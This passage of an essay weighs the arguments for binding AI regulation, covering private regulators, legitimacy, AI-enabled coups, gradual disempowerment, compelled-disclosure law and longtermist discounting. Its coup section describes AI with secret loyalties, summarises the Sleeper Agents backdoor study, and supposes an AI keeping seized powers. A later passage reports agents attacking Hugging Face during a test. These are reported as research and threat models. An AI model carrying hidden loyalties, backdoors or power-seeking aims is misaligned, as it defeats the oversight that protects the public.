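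For example, Congress could require that no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts by expert testers get a model to give working instructions for a listed weapon. One regulator might hire hackers to test this, and another might build an AI system to monitor the developer's models. Elected representatives would set the limit, and specialists would choose the method.

Developers would have a reason to prefer a lenient regulator, just as they do with auditors. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch regulators that fail to achieve the required outcome. This works well for common harms, because officials will soon notice if one regulator's banks approve three times as many fraudulent payments as another's.

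Judging private regulators by their safety records works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose a careful regulator's clients have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless one's clients have a 1 percent chance. After ten years, the careful regulator has a 99 percent chance of a clean record, and the careless one has a 90 percent chance. Officials could learn very little from either record. They would have to judge the regulators by tests and near misses instead, which requires much of the technical knowledge that the government wanted the regulators to provide.

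A simpler protection against lenient regulators is to stop developers from choosing them. According to Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), the SAFE AI Act would have the government assign the testers who check models before release. Assignment would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, but a tester would no longer lose business by failing a model.

### Getting people to accept the rules

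Even a rule that works well can collapse if the people living under it don't accept it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that someone is exercising power rightfully, rather than the right itself. On social media, platforms gave far more people a chance to speak, but many still objected that a few companies were setting the rules. Abiri expects the same conflict over AI, even over systems that behave well, and offers three principles for avoiding it:

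- **Integration:** institutions that people already recognize as speaking for them, such as legislatures and public agencies, should make the important rules.
- **Familiarity:** those institutions should publish the rules and the reasons for them in plain language and familiar forms, and keep a clear record of changes.
- **Contestation:** people affected by a decision should be able to get a prompt, impartial review that can correct both the decision and the rule behind it.

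SB 53 does well on integration because an elected legislature passed it. It is much weaker on contestation, since only the Attorney General can seek penalties and people put at risk by a model have no way to request a review of the model's release. The Fable order was weak on familiarity too, because the government published neither its reasons nor its standard.

Abiri also distinguishes "thin" legality, where rules are public, stable and consistently applied, from "thick" legality, where a political community also writes the rules and can challenge them. As an example of thick legality, Abiri suggests that public bodies could write and revise constitutions for AI models, as Anthropic does for Claude.

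People may accept power that nobody should have. Abiri cites a study in which Chinese respondents regarded policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate simply because they took legal form. Abiri warns that an AI company could similarly win trust with an impressive review board that changes nothing.

### Whether legislatures are too slow

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed, and the EU didn't enact it until 2024. This delay supports Amodei's complaint that legislatures are too slow, since companies replace their models every few months.

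Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, argues that a well-designed statute can solve much of this problem. In the statute, Congress would set companies' main duties, such as reporting incidents and proving to independent testers that a model is safe. An expert agency with its own funding would set the technical standards by firm deadlines. Senator Mark Kelly's framework, for example, would give agencies six months to define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules, so enforcement wouldn't depend entirely on the agency.

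If the agency missed a deadline, default rules would take effect. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to decide which wastes companies could safely bury. The law would ban burial of any waste the agency had not ruled on in time, which gave companies a reason to want the agency to finish its work.

OpenAI's June proposal has the opposite default and would let a developer release a model if the government's evaluation was late. Kornbluh says the government's AI testing center has a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for drug oversight at the Food and Drug Administration. The center could easily miss its deadlines on that budget, so the default might matter more than anything else in the law.

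Kornbluh wants specific duties partly because the Supreme Court has made broad delegation to agencies less reliable. The Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. But specific duties go out of date sooner, unless Congress sets the duty and the deadline in law and lets the agency change the tests.

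Congress would still have to pass the first statute, and Kornbluh's design can't speed that up. Congress can act very quickly in an emergency, as it did in March 1933 when it passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day, but by then thousands of banks had already failed.

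## Concentrated power, free speech and the power of the regulating state

In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. Even then, Hitler needed huge numbers of soldiers, police officers and civil servants to carry out his orders. Two arguments for binding AI rules start from the possibility that AI will end rulers' dependence on such people. Both treat democracy as something AI could damage, regardless of who has the right to decide what risks the public bears.

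### Seizing power with few helpers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a small group take over a country, even an established democracy:

1. Taking and keeping power has always required the cooperation of many people.
2. Some of those people may refuse or talk, which can stop the attempt.
3. AI could eventually do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and obey whoever controls it.
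4. A few executives or officials may control the most capable systems.
5. So a few people could seize power without persuading many others to help.

South Korea provides a recent example of the second step. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers avoided using force, which robots would have done only if someone had designed them to. Legislators got into the building and voted against the declaration, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it.

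A plot that needs more helpers is also harder to keep secret. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If it needs only ten people, the chance is about 90 percent. Real conspirators influence each other, so these numbers are only illustrative.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader instead of the law, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful AI abilities. Some experimental evidence suggests that secret loyalties are possible. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behavior survived standard safety training. A loyalty to one executive could work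 similarly, although nobody has shown that a model could keep it secret throughout a real coup.

The rest of the argument is mostly extrapolation. A coup also requires control of weapons, buildings and communications, and if an army kept people in its chain of command, they could still refuse orders. Rivals would have AI too, perhaps only months behind. Another criticism is that plotters would have to trust their AI with the powers they were stealing, and the AI might keep those powers for itself. That makes a coup riskier for the plotters, but it doesn't make one safer for everyone else.

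### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how democracy could be lost without anyone plotting to end it. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. As AI replaces that work, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which can spread the damage from the economy to government and culture. People could permanently lose control of their societies even if each AI system did what its operator asked.

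Individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, so the government has a strong reason to keep Americans healthy, educated and employed. If most revenue came from taxing AI companies instead, the government would lose much less of it by neglecting voters. Kulveit and colleagues make similar arguments about armies that no longer need recruits and legal systems too complex for people to understand without AI.

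Their main real-world evidence comes from "rentier states", whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil. These governments can buy the loyalty of elites and soldiers without taxing everyone else, and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The evidence is mixed, though. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make them less democratic. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they can't show what would happen in a state that needed neither.

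In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson criticized the argument that everyone could gradually lose power even to well-aligned AI. Davidson argued that even if wages disappeared, some people would still own capital, and governments could tax AI income and give people the money. Davidson also can't see why the leaders of a few countries and companies would let themselves lose power if truthful AI advisers were warning them. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a few people and guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to well-aligned AI.

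One reply is that power can become merely formal. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. However, kings lost that power only after Parliament had fought a civil war against one and overthrown another.

Davidson's criticism is a good argument against the claim that gradual disempowerment threatens all of humanity, but it does little to weaken the democratic argument. Democracy would still end if a few hundred owners and officials kept their power and everyone else lost theirs.

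Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as people organizing, striking and voting when a technology threatens them. The lawsuits, state laws and hostile polls of 2026 support this objection, since the public has noticed AI while people still have plenty of power. Davidson similarly thinks people could respond to a gradual problem as it emerges, with help from better information and AI. But strikes work only while employers need workers, so a society that waits for clear proof may have less leverage by the time that proof arrives.

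### Which rules would help

The table compares how far different rules could address the two dangers.

| Rule | Seizure of power by a small group | Institutions that stop needing people |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Helps only if it covers misuse by the developer's own leaders | Little effect |
| Incident reporting | Little effect, because the model is obeying its controllers | Little effect, because there may be no incident |
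| Audit of training and internal use | Could find secret loyalties | Could show how many decisions people have handed to AI |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps while companies still need staff | Little effect |
| Limits on government use of AI | Helps directly, if someone can enforce them | Could keep people in the police, courts and army |
| Tax on AI revenue | No effect | Supports people, but makes them depend on the state |

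Most of the safety laws enacted so far target accidents and misuse by outsiders. Suppose a chief executive used a frontier model to blackmail legislators and fake evidence against judges. Under SB 53, a model's crimes can count toward catastrophic risk if it acts without meaningful human oversight. That provision would not cover this case, because the executive would be overseeing the model. An employee who reported the plan might also lack the law's whistleblower protection, which covers reports of catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53.

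The EU's AI Act is broader and names democracy among the things it protects, but it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and those are some of the systems that would matter most in a coup.

None of these laws does much about gradual disempowerment. A model could pass every safety test and still replace every clerk in a tax office. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue to support people. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage. They also point out that redistribution can weaken democracy, because if the state pays everyone's income, citizens lose their economic leverage over the state and it gains leverage over them.

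They also propose measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and the number of major corporate decisions it makes. Regulators could collect these figures cheaply through a reporting rule, but the rule would have to cover the banks, employers and agencies that use AI as well as the developers.

### How safety rules could concentrate power

A strong argument against strict safety rules is that they could create the concentration of power they are supposed to prevent. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes this argument against the 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licenses, for frontier models. Jeremy Howard cofounded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI.

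Howard points out that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for harm. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore let the public use the model only through a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The developer's own staff will still have access to the full model, which is much more powerful. If AI becomes as important as many people expect, everyone who wants power will try to buy, steal or take control of that access. Howard also thinks an "undemocratic licensing board" that decides who can build the technology might become the most powerful group in the world.

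Howard would regulate uses instead. A hospital or power company would have to disclose that it was connecting AI to sensitive equipment, and the riskiest connections would need an audit first. Governments would also secure dangerous equipment such as DNA printers. Howard considers securing this equipment much less invasive than controlling the world's computers.

Parts of this argument have held up well. The Fable order let a few officials decide who could use a leading model. Government testing before release also gives a state early access to powerful tools. An agency that receives a model with new hacking abilities could pass it to the state's intelligence services before hospitals have fixed the flaws it finds. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release. An official who can delay a release by a month therefore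 has a lot of leverage and could demand user data or a chatbot that is more favorable to the president.

But power can become concentrated without licensing. Anthropic itself chose which organizations would get Mythos Preview. In a June 2026 thread that Willison quoted, Howard criticized the company for letting its own researchers use its top model for frontier research while saying it would sabotage others who tried. Howard argued that a company that wants AI to slow down should keep its own staff from using its best model. A binding rule on internal use could require that, although Howard would rather open up the technology than slow it down.

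Other parts of the 2023 essay have aged badly. Howard wrote that developing a model can't be harmful because models do harm only when someone uses them. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a rule limited to hospitals and power companies wouldn't have covered that. Howard also wrote "We have time", citing an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2043.

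Open-weight models, Howard's main alternative to central control, have powerful supporters. In July 2026, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir signed an open letter warning Washington against restricting them too heavily (Lichtenberg, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, so it has a financial interest in their use. AI pioneer Yann LeCun argued in a UN speech that exaggerated fears were driving rules that would destroy open-source AI (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*).

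Open weights would make it harder for one company or government to control who uses AI. They wouldn't make power equal, because a company that can run a million copies of a model can do far more than a university that can run a hundred. Open weights would also let terrorists use the same models as everyone else.

The centralization argument is therefore strong against licensing and secret orders, but much weaker against disclosure and audits, which give outsiders more information about powerful companies. Howard also supports some disclosure rules.

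### Limits on the regulating state

Supporters of strict rules can try to limit the power those rules give to officials, for example by dividing it between Congress, an independent agency and the courts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would also share powerful AI among independent bodies, so that a legislature or court investigating the executive wouldn't have weaker tools than the executive. Dividing power in these ways would slow decisions down, and it would fail if one party controlled all of these institutions.

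Another way is to make powers expire through a sunset clause. The part of the Patriot Act that the US government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk had an expiry date. Congress renewed it several times, so a sunset clause can be a weak limit. But in June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the program, the deadline helped force Congress to end bulk collection. A sunset clause works best when the public knows how officials have used the power, so it should require them to publish a report before each renewal.

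Neither measure stops a government from misusing its own AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI systems used by governments and armies should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that official contracts should include these requirements. Independent inspectors could check the systems for secret loyalties and keep logs of the orders the systems received. Buying from several developers would also make it harder for someone to control an army through AI that is secretly loyal to them.

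At the moment, a company's terms of use may be the main limit on how the government uses its AI. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On March 26, 2026, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the government, in an opinion that Mowshowitz called "scathing" in *AI #162*. The case suggests that courts can restrain officials who try to punish a developer. But relying on a company's terms is an odd way to protect democracy, because another company could accept the same contract without restrictions. A statute against mass surveillance would apply whichever company the Pentagon chose.

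### Compelled disclosure as a free-speech problem

Disclosure rules concentrate less power than licenses, but they face a constitutional objection in the United States because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. According to Lawfare, when companies challenge AI transparency laws, the result can depend on how strictly the court reviews those laws.

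The easiest test for a government to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court said the state could require him to disclose this. Under this test, a state can require sellers to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Lower courts have also accepted other purposes, such as protecting health.

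In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this test to a California law that required licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. It refused because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. The Court also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed centers, because California hadn't shown that the notice addressed a real problem and because the burden on the centers was too great.

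Where *Zauderer* does not govern, a court may review rules on commercial speech under intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial public interest without going much further than necessary. For most other compelled speech, it applies strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The law must then serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the most worrying precedent for supporters of AI disclosure. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that these reports weren't commercial speech, because they made companies express opinions on contested political questions. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and held that this part of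 the law was probably unconstitutional. Gazetteer SF (2024) quoted a critic who called the ruling "a blow" to society's ability to understand online platforms. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce those reporting requirements.

The free speech objection concerns political pressure on what chatbots say, as well as corporate secrets. Suppose a president who disliked a chatbot's answers made its developer publish a defense of how it handles questions about race and gender. Officials could use the report to pressure the company, which might change the answers to avoid trouble. This danger is plausible, since Trump already complained of ideological bias in models in his December 2025 order.

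### The xAI case

The main test for AI is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and whether any is synthetic. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and Judge Jesus Bernal denied its request for a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*.

xAI argued that the law compels speech, is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. It said the summaries would give competitors "a roadmap" to how it builds its models (Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*). Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI hadn't identified its own specifically enough, as PPC Land reported. On speech, the judge applied intermediate scrutiny. In the passage that Reason published, the court reasoned that the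 law gives people information they need to decide whether to use one company's model or another's.

xAI appealed. In July, California's Attorney General told the Ninth Circuit that such information is "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, also supported the law and argued that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. The court heard the appeal on November 18 and hadn't published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

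Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the decision could undermine other transparency laws, including future ones. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes AB 2013 as modest but says the case is worth following for the constitutional arguments it previews. The Ninth Circuit has also been considering a challenge to California's climate disclosure laws. At the January 2026 hearing, the judges focused on whether those laws compel commercial speech (Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Oral Argument Highlights*).

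### Applying the cases to safety frameworks

SB 53 would be harder than AB 2013 to defend as a regulation of commercial speech. A court can treat the training-data summary required by AB 2013 as information for customers, but the strongest reason for requiring a safety framework under SB 53 is to protect people who never buy or use the model. California can point to SB 53's findings on consumer protection, which seem minor compared with mass casualties but might matter a great deal in court.

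A developer could also argue that catastrophic risk is a contested idea, like disinformation. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary would still have to publish thresholds for it. The state's best answer is that SB 53 defines the risk and requires the company to disclose what it does about it. "We test every model for help with biological weapons" is a factual statement about the company's conduct, and the company can add that it considers the test a waste of time. But a published conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable is closer to an opinion.

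Courts might therefore treat the duties in SB 53 differently from one another. Requiring a company to publish a model's release date and intended uses fits *Zauderer* easily. Requiring it to publish a detailed assessment of catastrophic risk is more open to challenge. Confidential incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services are probably easier to defend, because the company doesn't have to speak to the public and regulators in many industries collect similar reports.

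If courts applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest. But a developer could argue that telling officials privately would serve that interest just as well as telling everyone. California might then have to rewrite the law so that developers disclosed the risks only to the state. Voters would then lose a way to check both the companies and the officials.

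## Duties to future generations

Voters alive today can read a published safety framework and punish politicians who ignore it. People born in 2226 can't, although decisions about AI this century may determine whether they exist and who governs them. The argument that governments should protect them goes like this:

1. Future people matter morally, as people alive now do.
2. There may be an enormous number of them.
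3. AI could prevent them from existing, or make their lives permanently worse.
4. Law can make that less likely.
5. So governments have a strong reason to pass such laws.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) go further and argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. The case for AI rules doesn't require this stronger claim, since a legislator who gives future people some weight, but less than present people, could still accept all five steps.

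### How many people, and what AI could do to them

Thornley's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper estimates that even a 0.1 percent chance of humanity lasting a billion years implies at least 100 trillion future people on average. If 10 billion people live in each century, a billion years would contain 100,000 trillion lives, and a thousandth of that is 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is ten billion times larger because it allows for space settlement and conscious computers. They also test their argument using the 100 trillion figure.

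The predictable effects of most decisions fade, so a huge future isn't enough by itself to justify acting for its sake. Nobody setting a tax rate in 1826 could have predicted its effect on people today. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for conditions that would last once they began. Extinction is the clearest case. AI could produce others, for example if a system took permanent control from humans, or if a dictator used AI police and soldiers to prevent any rebellion and then handed power to an AI with the same goals.

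In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century is at least 0.1 percent, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. If there would otherwise be 100 trillion future people, every $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives. The same $100 spent on malaria nets would save about 0.025 lives.

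Greaves and MacAskill call these figures conservative, but admit they have no hard quantitative evidence for them. The figures also describe spending on research and policy work, not the effect of a statute. And they depend on the problem being neglected, which is less true now that several legislatures have passed frontier AI laws.

The size of the future also makes the argument hard to use. At the $13 million that US transport officials would spend to prevent one death, 100 trillion lives are worth $1.3 billion trillion. A $20 billion rule would then break even if it reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 65 billion, a change nobody could measure. But a rule that accidentally raised the chance by the same amount would do about $20 billion of harm. On these numbers, a rule's value depends almost entirely on whether it makes catastrophe more or less likely, and its cost hardly matters.

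### What discounting does

A discount rate reduces the weight of a cost or benefit for each year until it occurs. At 3 percent a year, *N* lives *t* years from now count as *N*/1.03^*t* lives today. The table applies several rates to one billion lives 200 years from now.

| Annual discount rate | What one billion lives count as |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 billion |
| 0.5% | 369 million |
| 1% | 137 million |
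| 2% | 19 million |
| 3% | 2.7 million |
| 7% | 1,300 |

Discounting also limits how much the whole future can matter. If the population stays the same size, a 1 percent annual discount rate makes all future years together count as much as 100 years at full weight, even if humanity survives for a billion years. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument fails if people's well-being counts even modestly less because it comes later.

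US agencies discount the future benefits of regulation. According to the National Law Review, federal guidance from 2003 recommended rates of 3 and 7 percent, while a 2023 revision started at 2 percent and fell to 1.1 percent for effects in 2164 to 2172. The White House budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports. An agency that used 7 percent would give almost no weight to benefits for people living two centuries from now.

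### Whether a later life should count for less

The usual economic argument for discounting is that money can grow. In an example from Sunstein and Rowell (2007), a life is worth $8 million. At a 10 percent annual discount rate, saving a life 100 years from now would justify spending only about $580 today. If the government invested the $580 at 10 percent instead, it would have $8 million in a century and could save the life then.

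The growth of invested money is a good reason to discount future money, but it is a reason to discount future lives only if someone actually invests the money and can use it later to prevent the death. After human extinction, nobody would be left to spend the fund.

Economists also discount because they expect future people to be richer, so an extra $100 will matter less to them. Being richer doesn't make their deaths matter less, though. Another reason to discount is that future people may never exist. This is reasonable, but a rule to prevent extinction would change their chance of existing, so officials should estimate that chance with and without the rule instead of applying a fixed rate.

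The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that people may give more weight to their own generation, much as parents may favor their own children. This could justify some preference for people alive now, but it less clearly permits endangering later people for a modest benefit, since parents' freedom to favor their own children doesn't extend to harming other people's.

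Discounting can also protect the present generation from unreasonable demands. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible assumptions, giving future well-being full weight would require people to save more than two thirds of their income. But a limit on how much people must sacrifice would solve this problem too, without treating later lives as less valuable.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. If an official in 1526 had discounted future lives at 3 percent a year, one death that year would have counted as much as 2.6 million deaths in 2026. Few people today would accept that their ancestors were entitled to prevent one death at the expense of 2.6 million now.

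Discounting also affects people who are already alive. Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) points out that generations overlap. At a 3 percent discount rate, with 25 years between generations, a policy gives the lifetime welfare of people over 50 about twice the weight of their children's and four times the weight of their grandchildren's.

### How much weight people give to the future

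*Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, surveyed 197 economists and 29 philosophers who had published on the subject. More of them accepted a rate of 2 percent than any other, including 77 percent of economists and all but one of the philosophers who answered.

The 2 percent includes the expected growth in wealth, so it does not show agreement to discount future lives heavily. Nesje and colleagues also asked for the rate at which well-being itself should count for less because it comes later. The most common answer was zero, from 64 percent of philosophers and 25 percent of economists, and the median economist chose 0.5 percent. Only 15 philosophers gave numbers, so the philosophers' percentage is rough.

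The public may place less weight on future lives. Maureen Cropper and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 American households for a 1994 paper and found that the typical respondent considered saving one life today as good as saving 45 lives in 100 years. That implies a discount rate of nearly 4 percent a year. But the psychologist Shane Frederick found in 2003 that such answers vary widely with the wording of the question, so they are weak evidence of a settled public view.

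### People who would never exist

According to person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If everyone died tomorrow, the people who would have been born in 2226 would never exist, so on these views extinction would be terrible for people now alive but would not harm future generations.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI could also harm people who do exist. If a permanent dictatorship began this century, billions of people would still be born, but their lives would be worse.

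Someone who holds a strict person-affecting view can resist even this. A dictatorship would change who met whom and when they had children, so within a few generations it would rule over different people from those a free society would have had. None of them could say that they would have been better off in a free society. But the same reasoning implies that a government does no wrong to people in 2226 by ruining the climate, since they too would be different people. Most of us would reject the strict view for that reason.

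On a more moderate person-affecting view, concern for future people most strongly supports rules that prevent permanent oppression. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do little about this danger because they define catastrophe mainly by deaths and damage.

### Not knowing what a rule will do

Cluelessness is the worry that nobody can tell whether an action will make the far future better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill imagine that people in the Middle Ages who tried to help the distant future might have spread Christianity by force and never thought of supporting science.

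Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can act on the probabilities they have. Work on making AI safe may fail, but it would be too pessimistic to think it is as likely to do harm as good.

Duties to future generations are a more convincing justification for research than for strict laws. A licensing rule might stop a careless developer, or it might hold back careful ones while a less careful foreign lab catches up. It might also give a government the control over AI that it needs to become a permanent dictatorship. The harms on both sides would last, so a legislator can't assume that they cancel out or that the intended effect is larger.

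Cluelessness about long-term effects is a much better argument against a drastic rule than against requiring incident reports and audits, which are less likely to cause permanent harm and also produce knowledge that later governments can use. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about funding research, which can be valuable even if nobody yet knows a good way to improve the far future.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

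Greaves and MacAskill consider a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a million trillion people. The gamble saves a million people on average, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let the 1,000 die and save no one. Many people think taking the gamble would be fanatical, and Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

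Refusing all such gambles has a drawback, though. Suppose someone starts with a certain benefit and receives a series of offers, each of which makes the prize a thousand times larger but reduces the chance of winning by 1 percent. Each offer looks well worth taking, but after 3,000 of them the chance of winning is less than one in a trillion. To avoid ending up with such a tiny chance, the person has to turn down a vastly bigger prize at some point because the chance of winning it is very slightly lower.

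When governments regulate AI, they can mostly avoid the problem of fanaticism, which is giving too much weight to tiny chances of enormous benefits. The risk reduction of 1 in 100,000 in Greaves and MacAskill's example is ten times the one-in-a-million risk of death from driving 500 miles, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt on such a drive. The charge of fanaticism is stronger against a law whose supporters can only say that it might conceivably help. If the chance of a benefit is one in a trillion, the size of the future shouldn't be enough to justify the law.

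### Why high risk can make prevention less valuable

People who warn that humanity may soon go extinct often say that preventing extinction has astronomical value. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first claim undermines the second.

Suppose every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and humanity has a 20 percent chance of going extinct in each one. The chance of surviving this century is 80 percent, the chance of also surviving the next is 64 percent, and so on. Adding up these chances gives an expected future of four centuries. With a risk of *r* per century, the general formula is

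*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Suppose a law removes all of this century's risk but none of the later risk. Humanity is then certain to survive this century, and the future after that is still worth four more centuries. The law raises the total by only one century, from four to five. Halving this century's risk adds half a century, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent.

The same percentage-point cut in a century's risk is worth less when the risk is high, because surviving that century leaves a shorter expected future if all later centuries are just as dangerous. A reduction from 20 to 19 percent adds a twentieth of a century, while a reduction from 2 to 1 percent adds half a century.

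Thorstad's model would change if the risk fell later. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations pass through a "time of perils", when they have powerful technology but haven't learned to control it. The table gives the value, in centuries, of reducing this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent.

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
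|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing the risk now is worth far more if the period of danger is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts either is likely. People may become wiser or more cooperative, but probably not enough to reduce the risk a thousandfold. Space settlements would protect humanity from an asteroid, but an AI that had taken over the Earth could probably overcome a small colony on Mars.

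Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that manages the risks. This possibility matters most for AI policy, because if a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from later disasters, getting through this century would be worth a great deal. But control by a single entity is also what people worried about concentrated power most want to prevent.

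Supporters of the long-term argument don't have to be confident that the danger will pass. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01 percent, and a 90 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent forever. The cut is then worth about 16 centuries on average. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

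Even if Thorstad is right, AI rules could still be worth having. If 10 billion people live in a century, a law that reduced this century's risk from 20 to 19.8 percent would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk could be quite valuable. His argument refutes the claim that any reduction is worth almost any price, so the cost of a rule matters again.

### Whether a democracy may act for people who can't vote

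The economist Stephen Marglin thought a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens. An earlier economist, Arthur Pigou, considered government a trustee for the unborn as well. If Marglin is right, Congress should protect people in 2226 only as far as today's voters care about them.

Voters care about posterity to some extent, and they often authorize governments to act on that concern. In a 2021 study, Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler found that about two in five national constitutions mentioned future generations. Germany's constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly out of responsibility to future generations. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court struck down part of a climate law because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. The court based its decision on the freedom of young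 people already alive, and said that people not yet born had no fundamental rights.

Wales has gone further than most governments in legislating for future generations. A 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the long term and created a Future Generations Commissioner to monitor them. The commissioner can review their decisions and make recommendations, which public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow unless they have good reason not to. But the commissioner can't overrule them, and the law doesn't bind private companies such as AI developers.

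International commitments are weaker still. In September 2024, UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which promises to take future people's interests into account but sets no penalties for governments that don't.

These laws show that protecting future generations can be a legitimate public purpose, but not that citizens accept longtermism. Most of them concern the environment, and a voter can want clean rivers for their grandchildren without believing that the interests of 100 trillion unborn people should dominate the budget.

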